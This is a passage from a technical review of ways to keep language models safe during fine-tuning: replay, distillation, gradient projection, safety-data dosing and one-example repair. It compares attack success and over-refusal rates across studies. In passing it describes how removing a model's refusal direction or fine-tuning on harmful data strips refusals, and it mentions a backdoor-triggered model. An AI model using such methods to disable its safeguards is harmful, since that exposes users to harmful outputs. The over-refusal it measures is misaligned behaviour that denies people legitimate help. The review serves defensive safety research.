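A-GEM can block a harmful step, but it never takes a step to reduce the safety loss. In the two-parameter example from the previous section, the task needs $u+v=1$ and safety needs $v=0$. At the starting point $(0,0)$ the safety gradient is zero, so the gradients don't conflict, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the first step goes to $(0.1, 0.1)$. There the task gradient is $(-0.8, -0.8)$ and the safety gradient is $(0, 0.1)$. These conflict, so A-GEM projects the task gradient to $(-0.8, 0)$. From then on only $u$ changes, and training ends at $(0.9, 0.1)$. The final safety loss is 0.005,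 far below the 0.125 from training on the task alone, but A-GEM never reverses the first step's increase in $v$.

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) fills this gap by adding the safety gradient back after the projection, so each step follows $\tilde g + \rho\,g_{\text{safe}}$, where $\rho$ sets the strength of the safety term. In the two-parameter example, the first step still raises $v$ to 0.1 because the safety gradient is zero at the start. Every later step shrinks $v$, and training leads to $(1, 0)$, where both losses are zero.

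### Six methods on harmless and poisoned data

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared these methods in the setting of a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data. They first trained the pretrained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset. Half were harmful prompts paired with refusals, and half were harmless prompts that looked harmful, paired with helpful answers. They then fine-tuned this model with LoRA on school maths problems (GSM8K), sentiment classification of sentences from film reviews (SST2) or Python programming. The safety examples they mixed in amounted to 5% of the task data, an $r$ of 4.8%.

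In a second set of runs, 10% of the customer's data was harmful requests with harmful answers. The table gives the attack success rate, as judged by Llama Guard and averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

| Method | Maths | Sentiment | Code | Maths, 10% harmful | Sentiment, 10% harmful | Code, 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.9 |
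| Supervised replay | not reported | not reported | not reported | 5.8 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| DER | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 6.8 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |

On harmless maths data, DER cut the attack success rate from 66.0% to 0.5%, while the share of maths problems solved fell from 24.8% to 22.0%. A-GEM did almost as well. Elastic weight consolidation, which stores no examples and penalises changes to important weights, left the rate at 44.8%. MagMax, which merges the weights of the safety-trained and fine-tuned models, left it at 16.0%.

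The researchers did not report plain supervised replay on harmless data, so DER's result there doesn't show that distillation is better than supervised replay. The closest method was Refresh Learning, which trains on stored answers and adds a step that makes the network partly unlearn. Its attack success rate was 0.2% or lower on all three tasks, although accuracy on film reviews fell from 95.4% to 87.3%. With 10% harmful data, the researchers did test supervised replay, and DER had a lower attack success rate on every task, by 3.5 points on maths, 5.5 on code and only 0.5 on film reviews.

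The set-up also favoured every method that used a buffer, because the stored examples came from the same dataset that had taught the model to refuse. The terms for mismatched safety data in Chen and colleagues' bound therefore disappear.

A-GEM's attack success rate rose sharply once the data contained harmful answers. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to the direct conflict between the two objectives, which gradient projection is known to handle badly. In the two-parameter example, exact projection would stop the model from learning the harmful data at all. In real training, each check uses the gradient from a small random batch and holds only for very small steps, so some damage still occurs, and A-GEM does not repair it.

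Yi and colleagues measured the conflict between task and safety gradients on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 using cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients pointing the same way, 0 for gradients at right angles and -1 for opposite ones. The similarity was 0.02 on purely harmless data, -0.05 with 25% harmful data and -0.16 when all the data was harmful. This fits the distinction between incidental and inherent conflict, although even -0.16 means an angle of only about 99 degrees. Many individual batches can also conflict when the overall figure is near zero, which would explain why A-GEM helped on harmless data too.

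Learning without Forgetting (LwF) stored no safety examples and instead trained the model to keep its original internal states on the customer's own data. Its attack success rate rose to 55.6% with 20% harmful data in the maths set and 59.9% with 30%, while DER's rose only to 3.5% and 4.8%. LwF has no independent source of safe behaviour, so it depends entirely on what the customer uploads. Its good results with 10% harmful data may be a reporting error, because they match its results on harmless data to the decimal on all three tasks.

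DER needed few safety examples. With harmful data in the maths set, 250 safety examples gave an attack success rate of 2.3%, 150 gave 2.4%, and 50 (about 1% of the mixture) gave 3.5%. DER also reduced the attack success rate on maths from 83.7% to 7.1% for Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% for Gemma-2B.

DER left the model with more over-refusal than plain fine-tuning did. Alssum and colleagues measured the average refusal rate on three sets of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The rate was about 1% after plain fine-tuning. With DER, it was 14.4% after fine-tuning on maths, 8.9% after film reviews and 16.1% after code. It was at most 3.0% with LwF and as high as 23.5% with Lisa, a method that alternates between safety and task data. The researchers did not report the rate before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether DER caused these refusals or preserved them.

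### Separating the two signals

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) used the same buffer to test a supervised replay loss, a distillation loss, both and neither, and compared each result with the starting model. Their main models were Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (2023) and Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024).

Each model learned three tasks in sequence: Python code completion, summaries of German news articles and multiple-choice science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and the same 500 safety examples accompanied every task. The safety examples came from WildJailbreak and consisted of 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. The researchers measured harmful compliance by harmful answers to 240 requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They measured over-refusal on the 250 safe prompts from XSTest and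 on 500 from OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless requests that models often refuse.

Without replay, the attack success rate ended above its starting point in all six possible task orders. On average it rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. Llama's final rate depended heavily on the order, ranging from 19.6% in the best to 52.1% in the worst. It averaged 47.7% when the science questions came last, 30.8% when summaries did and 22.1% when code did. But when the science questions came first, training on them raised the rate only to 10.4%. How much damage a dataset appears to do can therefore depend on what the model learned before it.

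Erosion lessened at the end of one task order, when Mistral's rate fell from 72.9% to 57.9% as it learned code, the last task. Erosion also occurred without varied tasks. Three consecutive rounds of code training, with a third as much data in total, raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama.

The table shows how the four kinds of training compare, as percentages averaged over three of the task orders.

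| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: OR-Bench-Hard refused | Mistral: XSTest refused | Llama: attack success | Llama: OR-Bench-Hard refused | Llama: XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 72.4 | 4.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 69.6 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 38.3 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| Supervised replay | 1.0 | 66.4 | 28.0 | 1.2 | 77.2 | 24.9 |
| Distillation (DER) | 46.7 | 18.1 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 74.9 | 4.5 |
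| Both (DER++) | 7.1 | 60.5 | 17.3 | 1.4 | 72.3 | 10.5 |

Distillation stopped the erosion on both models, but Mistral still gave harmful answers to nearly half of the harmful requests, because the original model did too. Supervised replay cut that share to 1.0%, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the difficult harmless requests, up from 13.0%.

Llama started with the opposite fault. It rarely gave harmful answers but refused 72.4% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts. Distillation preserved this fault too, while plain fine-tuning removed most of it, along with much of the model's safety. Supervised replay could hardly increase Llama's refusals of those prompts, but it raised refusals on XSTest from 4.8% to 24.9%.

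These differences are much larger than the noise. The researchers repeated one task order with three random seeds, and the standard deviation of the attack success rate was at most 2.5 points. They also repeated plain fine-tuning with the same batches and number of updates as the replay runs, and the average rate changed by at most 3.3 points. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, tested on a single task order, showed the same pattern with smaller differences. Its attack success rate started at 2.1% and ended at 15.4% after plain fine-tuning, 2.1% with distillation and 1.2% with supervised replay. Its refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard prompts rose from 79.0% to 82.4% with distillation and 91.6% with supervised replay.

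Supervised replay had more weight in this experiment than the number of safety examples would imply. With 500 safety examples and 5,000 task examples, $\lambda$ would normally be 0.1. But Ruellan and Benavides-Prado averaged the safety loss and the task loss separately within each batch, so a single safety example made the safety loss count in full. If the computer processed all 16 examples in a batch together, about 78% of batches contained a safety example, and $\lambda$ was effectively about 0.8. With groups of four, the size used for Gemma, it was about 0.3. This heavy weighting may have caused some of the over-refusal. Setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both to 1 doesn't make the two signals equally strong, because squared logit differences and log-probabilities are on different scales. The researchers did not vary these weights.

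Combining the signals gave results between the two extremes, though not halfway. Supervised replay lowered Mistral's attack success rate by 68.6 points when added to plain fine-tuning and by 39.6 points when added to distillation. Over all six task orders, the attack success rate with DER++ ended at 7.4% for Mistral and 1.1% for Llama, below the starting model's rate every time. On a set of toxic requests from OR-Bench, however, Llama with DER++ gave harmful answers to 4.7%, slightly more than the original model's 4.1%.

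None of this was visible in the task scores. Mistral's average score for code completion rose from 9.8 before training to between 53.2 and 54.1 under all four kinds of training. A developer who checked only task scores could not have distinguished a model that refused 4% of difficult harmless requests from one that refused 66%. Replay also slightly reduced forgetting of the earlier tasks.

### Keeping the starting model or moving past it

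Distillation trains the model to keep behaving like the original model, while supervised replay trains it to give the stored answers. If the original model already behaves as the developer wants, the two methods can give similar results, as they did for Llama's attack success rate. If it doesn't, distillation preserves its faults, while supervised replay can correct them or replace them with new ones.

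Distillation preserved Mistral's faults even though every safety example in the buffer was one that Mistral already handled correctly. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept a harmful request only if the original model had refused it, and a harmless one only if the model had helped. Matching the original model's scores on those examples kept Mistral close to its original behaviour on other requests, including the half of the HarmBench requests it had answered harmfully. The filtering also makes the supervised result more striking, because training on refusals of requests that Mistral already refused made it refuse nearly all the others.

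For a well-behaved starting model, distillation can make better use of a small buffer. Yi and colleagues compared the two targets within their projection method, using Gemma 3 and 1,000 examples of film-review data, a tenth of them harmful. They matched probabilities instead of logits, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

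$$L_{\text{KL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim B}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(P_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right].$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights. With 10 safety examples, matching the original model's outputs gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, compared with 31.5% for supervised replay, which needed at least 100 examples to become comparably safe. A stored answer supplies one correct token at each position, while the original model's probabilities also rank the alternatives.

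Distillation used 27.7 gigabyte-hours (memory multiplied by time), nearly double the 14.4 used by the supervised version. Plain fine-tuning used 7.3. Yi and colleagues measured only harmful answers and task accuracy, so their results do not show whether either version increased over-refusal.

Their result is compatible with the finding that supervised replay made Mistral much safer than distillation did, because the two starting models differed in safety. Gemma 3 had safe behaviour that the training data undermined, so staying close to the original model was a good target. Mistral's original outputs were a poor target because it gave harmful answers to half the test requests before any fine-tuning. A developer should therefore measure the starting model's attack success rate and over-refusal before choosing between the two methods.

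A student does not always take on its teacher's faults, though. *SafeSteer* (2026) deliberately altered a teacher so that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, then trained a student on its outputs. The student learned safer behaviour without the over-refusal. The 805 instructions were ordinary ones, so the student might still refuse harmless prompts that look dangerous. What a student learns from its teacher evidently depends on which parts of the teacher's output it is trained to match.

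### Why the studies rate DER's over-refusal differently

Alssum and colleagues reported that DER raises over-refusal considerably, while Ruellan and Benavides-Prado reported that it barely does. Much of this disagreement comes from the teams' different baselines. Alssum and colleagues compared DER with plain fine-tuning, which makes a model refuse almost nothing, while Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared it with the starting model. On OR-Bench-Hard, their Llama model refused 74.9% of prompts after distillation, 2.5 points more than the starting model and 64 points more than the same model after plain fine-tuning.

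The starting model is the better comparison for seeing what DER does to a model. Plain fine-tuning is also relevant to someone deciding whether to use DER, since that is what they would otherwise do. But the plainly fine-tuned model's low over-refusal comes with a high attack success rate, so a careful developer wouldn't want to release it.

The experiments differed in other ways as well:

| | Alssum and colleagues | Ruellan and Benavides-Prado |
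|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Pretrained model that the researchers safety-trained themselves | Off-the-shelf chat model |
| Buffer | 250 or 500 examples, described as unsafe prompts with refusals | 350 harmful and 150 harmless examples |
| Task data in the over-refusal test | 10% harmful, judging by the matching attack success rates | Harmless |
| Over-refusal score | Average of three benchmarks | Two benchmarks, reported separately |

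The teacher could explain much of what remains. If the safety-trained Llama-2 already refused about 15% of the harmless test prompts, DER only preserved that behaviour. A buffer containing only refusals could also have shifted the model towards refusing, since it would include none of the original model's helpful answers. Nobody has tested these factors separately, so the effect of each is unknown.

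Ruellan and Benavides-Prado varied the composition of the buffer in two task orders on Mistral with DER++. Raising the share of harmless examples from 30% to 50%, while keeping the buffer at 500 examples, lowered refusals on OR-Bench-Hard from 58.8% to 48.0% in one order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in the other. The attack success rate rose from 8.3% to 13.8% and from 6.7% to 7.9%, respectively. Even when harmless examples made up half the buffer, Mistral refused more than three times as many prompts as the 13.0% it had refused at the start.

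The type of harmless example may be part of the problem. The harmful requests in that buffer were direct, while the harmless ones were in the style of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced WildJailbreak, describes using language models to rewrite harmless prompts with real jailbreak tactics. GPT-3.5 then wrote the answers. A model can fit such a buffer by refusing direct requests that sound dangerous and answering elaborate ones. The prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard are mostly direct requests that sound dangerous, so a model that had learned this shortcut would refuse many of them. Replacing the rewritten prompts with direct harmless ones would test this explanation.

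### The refusal direction

The attack success rate measures how often a model refuses, but not whether it still does so by the same internal process. One way to check is to track the refusal direction, which *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The refusal direction $r$ is the average of these activations over harmful prompts minus their average over harmless ones, at a chosen layer and token position.

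The researchers could remove this direction from the model's activations $a$ by calculating

$$a' = a - \hat r\,\hat r^\top a,$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. With the direction removed, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When the researchers added the direction instead, the models refused even harmless ones, such as a request for the health benefits of yoga.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that developers can't check a model's safety after an update by measuring how far this direction has turned, because the turn reflects only how much the model has changed. On Mistral, the cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.976 after distillation, 0.718 after supervised replay and 0.737 after plain fine-tuning. The direction turned by almost the same amount in the last two models, yet one gave harmful answers to 1.0% of harmful requests and the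 other to 69.6%.

On Llama, supervised replay also made refusals much less dependent on the direction. Removing the direction eliminated 69% of refusals in the original model and 71% after distillation, but only 6% after supervised replay. The researchers had recalculated the direction for each model, so an outdated direction can't explain the difference. The gap was smaller on Mistral, where removing the direction eliminated 32% of refusals after distillation and 19% after supervised replay.

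Supervised replay may have taught Llama to refuse in a different way, or spread refusal over several directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different kinds of refusal have different directions, and that the directions for safety refusals are more like one another than like the directions for refusing requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado note that another layer or another single direction could also explain their result, since they examined one layer per model and tested removal on only 60 prompts. They also used fixed harmful requests, so it remains unknown whether the refusals that supervised replay produces are easier or harder to break with a deliberate attack.

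## How much safety data is enough

The usual advice is to mix in a few hundred safety examples, or 3% to 5% of the task data. It comes from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, in which Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) taught refusals to models that had none. Preserving a model's existing refusals is a different problem, and in later experiments the amount needed ranged from a single example to more than the largest amount tested.

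### The origin of the advice

Bianchi and colleagues trained the pretrained models LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B with LoRA on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus up to 2,000 safety examples, for up to four passes through the data. They made the safety examples from questions that people had written to draw harmful answers out of a chatbot. GPT-3.5 Turbo turned these questions into instructions and wrote safe answers, most of them refusals.

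Without safety data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. They also used a scoring model to rate harmfulness from 0 to 4. The average score began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, which is 2.5% to 5% of the task data, or an $r$ of 2.4% to 4.8%. General ability hardly changed. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, was 77.2% without safety data and 77.1% with 2,000 safety examples.

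The scoring model was trained only on attempts to provoke harm, and it rated ordinary helpful answers as harmful too, so a model being tested could improve its score just by refusing more. Bianchi and colleagues trained a second scoring model on data that also included helpful answers and found the same pattern.

At the high end, with 2,000 safety examples (an $r$ of 9.1%), LLaMA 7B gave over-cautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest. The researchers suspect that the training data had too few harmless prompts of this kind.

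Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) measured the curve more finely in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*. They used the same collection of safety examples and 20,000 Alpaca examples, but trained Llama 2 7B for three passes and averaged over ten random draws of safety data. On attack-enhanced requests from SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark, the attack success rate fell from roughly 58% without safety data to 50.7% with 50 safety examples, 27.4% with 150, 14.4% with 250, 8.7% with 500 and 7.1% with 1,000.

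Each additional 100 examples removed about 18 percentage points between 50 and 250 examples, but only about 0.3 points between 500 and 1,000. The curve flattens at roughly a few hundred examples, at least for this model and training recipe.

### Mixing that fell short

Qi and colleagues drew on the same collection of safety examples but mixed them into the training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had already aligned. With Alpaca as the task data, the harmfulness rate was 31.8% with no safety examples, 21.8% with 250, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. Before fine-tuning it was 5.5%. The first 250 examples prevented more than a third of the damage, and the next 750 made no measurable difference. (The gap between 19.7% and 22.1% is only eight answers out of 330.)

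The amount of safety data mattered more when the task data was harmful, but even the largest amount didn't return the harmfulness rate to its starting level. Training on 100 harmful examples raised the rate from 1.8% to 91.8%. Mixing in 10 safety examples brought it down to 72.1%, while 50 brought it to 26.4% and 100 to 23.0%. Training on 10 conversations about an absolutely obedient agent raised the rate from zero to 87.3%, and mixing in 10 safety examples cut it to 13.0%. In both cases, the largest amount of safety data made up half of the mixture.

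Qi and colleagues expected this shortfall because they doubted that imitating some refusals would align the model as well as OpenAI's reinforcement learning from human feedback had. Badly matched answers probably don't explain it, since a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the safety answers. The Alpaca runs also made only one pass through the data, which may be too little training for a small share of safety data to take full effect.

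### Repair with one example

Far fewer examples can be enough to restore a model's safety after fine-tuning has damaged it. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on various harmful and harmless datasets, then trained them for 10 more passes on a single safety example, the question "How can I bypass system security checks?" followed by a two-sentence refusal.

Training on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's attack success rate from 1.5% to 95.5%, and repairing the model with a single safety example lowered the rate to 0.0%. The corresponding figures were 23.6%, 98.5% and 16.4% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, and 12.1%, 98.8% and 10.0% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The repair also worked after harmless training on summarising conversations, which had raised Llama's rate to 30.9%. The single example lowered it to 0.0% without changing the summary score.

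In harder cases on Llama, the repair still brought the rate to 0.0% after training on 1,000 harmful examples, and after training on a harmful dataset that contained the repair question with a malicious answer. It also worked on a model trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The researchers used 10 examples to repair GPT-4.1, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least that many, and its rate fell from 96.4% to 0.0%.

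The choice of example made a difference. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, three general refusals left rates of harmful answers between 0.0% and 0.3%, while refusals to write malware and to give financial advice left rates of 16.4% and 15.2%. Zhang and colleagues used a search algorithm to pick their main example from 256 candidates, choosing the one that would bring the model's answers to harmful requests closest to the original model's without disturbing its answers on the task. The other general refusals worked about as well.

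Like Guo and colleagues' repair with 10 examples, these results suggest that most of a model's knowledge of harmful requests survives fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues did not run an over-refusal benchmark. The repaired models kept their scores on the tasks and on general tests, so they were not refusing everything. But the repair left Mistral with a lower attack success rate than it had originally. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, supervised replay also lowered Mistral's attack success rate below its original level, and it greatly increased over-refusal.

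### The low-rank explanation

Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to the shape of the safety gradient. For each weight matrix, the gradient of the loss on an example is itself a matrix. Singular value decomposition splits it into independent directions with strengths $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, and the share of the gradient's energy in the strongest $k$ directions is

$$\text{CER}(k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

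In Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest 20 of thousands of possible directions held 92% of the energy. The directions from one general refusal overlapped with those from the average gradient over all 256 candidates by 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. If different refusals push the weights in nearly the same directions, one refusal can replace many. The researchers tested this by moving damaged models' weights along only the strongest directions. Using 20 to 50 directions was enough to restore refusals, but moving the weights too far made the models refuse harmless requests.

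This pattern is partly automatic, because any short example has a low-rank gradient, whether or not it concerns safety. One example's gradient for a weight matrix can't have more independent directions than the example has tokens. The paper does not report the same figures for ordinary examples. Its experiment on the weights is better evidence, because it shows that changing a few directions is enough to change behaviour.

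They also proved that, under certain assumptions about the loss, the number of training steps needed depends on the number of important directions, not on the model's size. Consistent with this, repair took at most 10 passes on the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2. But the theorem covers only the loss on the safety example itself, so it doesn't explain why the model starts refusing other harmful requests again.

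### Repair and prevention

The one-example result is little help in deciding how much safety data to mix into an update. Every training step in repair lowers the safety loss, whereas a single safety example mixed with 5,000 task examples would appear once per pass, and the task data would determine almost every step.

In the two-parameter example, training on the task alone ended at $(0.5, 0.5)$. Repair then trains on the safety loss alone, so each step shrinks $v$ by 10% at a learning rate of 0.1, and $v$ halves in about seven steps. With 1% replay, halving took about 1,400 steps.

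Repair leaves $u$ at 0.5, however, so the task loss rises from 0 to 0.125 as $v$ approaches zero. Rehearsal ends at $(1, 0)$, where both losses are zero. The real models had more room to regain safety without losing task performance, since one repair example barely affected their task scores. With more repair examples, though, Zhang and colleagues saw task scores drop noticeably while safety hardly improved.

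Experiments on OpenAI's models also suggest that safety examples work better when they come after harmful ones than when the two are mixed. GPT-3.5 Turbo still had a harmfulness rate of 72.1% after training on 10 safety examples mixed with 100 harmful ones, while training on 10 safety examples after 100 harmful ones brought GPT-4.1's attack success rate to zero. The models, judges and safety examples differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the gap is very large.

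A developer can mix safety data into the update and then check whether the model needs repair. Repair alone has to be repeated after every update, and it works only if the developer is the last person to train the model.

### Why percentages don't transfer

The table compares the amounts of safety data used across studies. Where the last column gives two figures, the first is the percentage of harmful answers without the safety data and the second is the percentage with it.

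| Study and model | Task examples | Safety examples | r | Passes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues, LLaMA 7B | 20,000 | 500 | 2.4% | Up to 4 | Much lower harm score |
| Bianchi and colleagues, LLaMA 7B | 20,000 | 2,000 | 9.1% | Up to 4 | Over-caution on more than half of harmless test prompts |
| Pham and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 20,000 | 250 | 1.2% | 3 | 58 → 14.4 |
| Pham and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 20,000 | 1,000 | 4.8% | 3 | 58 → 7.1 |
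| Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | About 52,000 | 1,000 | 1.9% | 1 | 31.8 → 22.1 |
| Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100, all harmful | 100 | 50% | 5 | 91.8 → 23.0 |
| Alssum and colleagues, Llama-2-7B with distillation | 5,000, a tenth harmful | 250 | 4.8% | 3 | 76.7 → 2.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, repair | None | 1 | 100% | 10 | 95.5 → 0.0 |

(The fifth row assumes that Qi and colleagues used the whole of Alpaca. The studies also used different test requests and judges, so small differences between rows mean little.)

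A 4.8% share of safety data was 1,000 examples for Pham and colleagues but only 250 for Alssum and colleagues. The latter cite the earlier LLaMA work for the rule that safety data equal to up to 5% of the task data is enough. Applied literally, this means a developer with 400 task examples would add 20 safety examples and one with a million would add 50,000, but neither number follows from the evidence. The absolute count matters because the examples have to cover many kinds of request, although with distillation even 50 examples worked nearly as well as 250.

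The training schedule also changes the effective amount of safety data. Four passes over 250 examples give the model as many safety examples as one pass over 1,000, but with less variety. At an $r$ of 2.4%, a batch of 128 contains about three safety examples on average, but with a batch size of five, only about one batch in nine contains any. In the batches without any, only the task data updates the weights. A high learning rate makes each of those updates larger, and safety behavior can erode within the first few steps. The weighting of the loss also matters. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado averaged the loss in a way that made 500 safety examples count for several times their share.

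How safe the model is before fine-tuning also affects the result. With 100 random safety examples, Pham and colleagues measured a harm score of 1.80 for the pretrained Llama 3 and 0.83 for its instruction-tuned version, on the same 0-to-4 scale. They did not report scores for these two models without safety data, so some of the gap was probably there from the start. Still, a developer who needed a score below 1 could stop at 100 examples with the instruction-tuned model but not with the pretrained one.

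The type of task data can matter more than the share of safety data. In Qi and colleagues' test with 100 harmful examples, safety data made up half of the mixture, but nearly a quarter of the model's answers were still harmful. This is expected when the task data inherently conflicts with the safety data.

### Whether more is always safer

Extra safety data often increases over-refusal more than it improves safety. Pham and colleagues found that over-refusal rose with the number of safety examples while the safety gains shrank. *DataRx* (2026) reports the same trade-off for three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters trained on maths problems.

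The rest of the mixture can matter as much as the number of refusals. The developers of *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a small Brazilian Portuguese model, increased their harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465 but kept the same amount of general data. The general data's share of the mixture fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring the share fixed most of the problem, and repeating examples of help for people in crisis fixed the rest. (They measured this on only 34 prompts.)

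*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows more clearly what harmless examples can do. Its 8-billion-parameter model, trained only on harmful prompts, refused 74% to 84% of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts of this kind doubled the amount of safety data and cut the refusal rate to between 30% and 51%, but made the model slightly less safe. The attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 5.1% with the hardest harmful prompts and from 3.1% to 7.9% with random ones.

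More safety data doesn't make up for training on the wrong kind of answer. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on refusal statements, on reasons for refusing, and on both. Training on reasons alone caused the fewest false refusals at every dataset size from 256 to 2,048 examples.

Adding more safety data can increase harmful answers. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, found that harm fell as $r$ increased to 10%, then usually rose again as $r$ approached 30%. *DataRx* reports a similar rise in some cases and suggests that the model overfits to the kinds of risk covered by its safety examples, but does not test this. The composition of the safety data can also change as more is added, for example if the most useful examples run out first. Neither Bianchi and colleagues nor Pham and colleagues saw harm rise again, but their highest shares of safety data were 9.1% and 4.8%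 respectively, below the range where Fang and colleagues saw the rise.

### Choosing an amount

For a small open model and harmless task data, a few hundred safety examples are a reasonable first try. They should include many harmless requests with helpful answers. The developer can then train versions with, for example, 0, 100, 300 and 1,000 safety examples, using the real task data and training settings, and choose the smallest number beyond which the attack success rate stops falling. If the rate levels off well above its value before fine-tuning, as it did for GPT-3.5 Turbo, changing the training target or repairing the model after fine-tuning is more promising than adding another thousand examples.

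The developer should also compare over-refusal at every dose with the starting model's, and repeat the most promising runs with different random seeds.

The size of the test set limits what any of these comparisons can show. With 330 harmful requests and a true failure rate of 5%, chance can move the measured rate by more than two points in either direction. A model with no failures on 330 requests could still have a true failure rate of about 0.9%. Reliably telling a 4% rate from a 5% rate takes several thousand requests per model.

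None of the amounts of safety data reported in these studies applies directly to a current frontier model. The newest commercial model tested was GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and Zhang and colleagues did not vary the number of safety examples for it.

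## Choosing which safety examples to include

Publicly available safety datasets hold thousands of examples, and most of the experiments described so far drew a few hundred of them at random. Several teams have developed selection rules that usually beat random choice, but the gains are modest when the pool of examples is good, and the rules differ on whether refusals are worth including.

### Refusals from every category of harm

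Pham and colleagues drew on the same 2,483 safety examples as Bianchi and colleagues. Pham's team used a classifier to sort them into four types according to whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it.

| Type | Request | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a harmful request | Outline steps to steal from Starbucks. | Declines and recommends legal ways to get things |
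| Safe answer to a harmful request | Research religions with customs considered intolerable to others. | Lists controversial practices and urges respect |
| Refusal of a harmless request | Research the laws regarding store robberies in Kentucky. | Says robbery is illegal and warns of the consequences |
| Answer to a harmless request | Demonstrate how to cook something. | Asks what the user would like to cook |

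They then added 50 random examples of one type at a time to 20,000 Alpaca examples and trained a model on each mixture. Across ten draws, refusals of harmful requests lowered harmfulness the most. Helpfulness hardly differed between the types.

Under the resulting selection rule, a language model labels each example with one or more categories of harm. The developer then keeps only refusals of harmful requests and selects equal numbers from every category. The table gives the average harm score (from 0 to 4) for Llama 2 7B on 700 harmful prompts. Without safety data, the score was 2.37.

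| Safety examples | Random | Equal categories | Equal categories, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

With 150 examples, using the full rule instead of random selection cut the score from 1.48 to 1.19. By interpolation, a developer would need about 205 random examples to reach 1.19, or about 55 more. The attack success rate fell from 27.4% to 20.4%, which also corresponds to about 205 random examples. Saving 55 examples matters if experts have to write each one, but not to a developer who already has 2,483. By 1,000 examples, the difference between the two methods is about as small as the uncertainty in the scores.

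The paper's best-known figure, 0.05%, is too low by a factor of ten. Its abstract reports that adding only 0.05% more training data reduced harmfulness by up to 41%, and the published version, *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025), repeats both numbers. The only result that matches the 41% is a drop in harmfulness from 2.37 to 1.39, with 100 safety examples added to 20,000 task examples, an addition of 0.5%. An addition of 0.05% would be 10 examples, and the smallest number tested was 50.

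That result also came from a different version of the rule, which picks the refusals most similar to labelled examples of each category in another dataset. This version always selects the same examples, so there is only one score, with no margin of error. The score rose from 1.39 to 1.44 when 50 more examples were added, which suggests the 1.39 was partly luck. A random set of 100 examples cut the score by 22%.

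Pham and colleagues compared the rule in the table with random selection on four more models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, using 50 and 100 examples for each. The rule gave a lower harm score in all eight comparisons, although the gap was small on Mistral with 100 examples (0.70 against 0.72).

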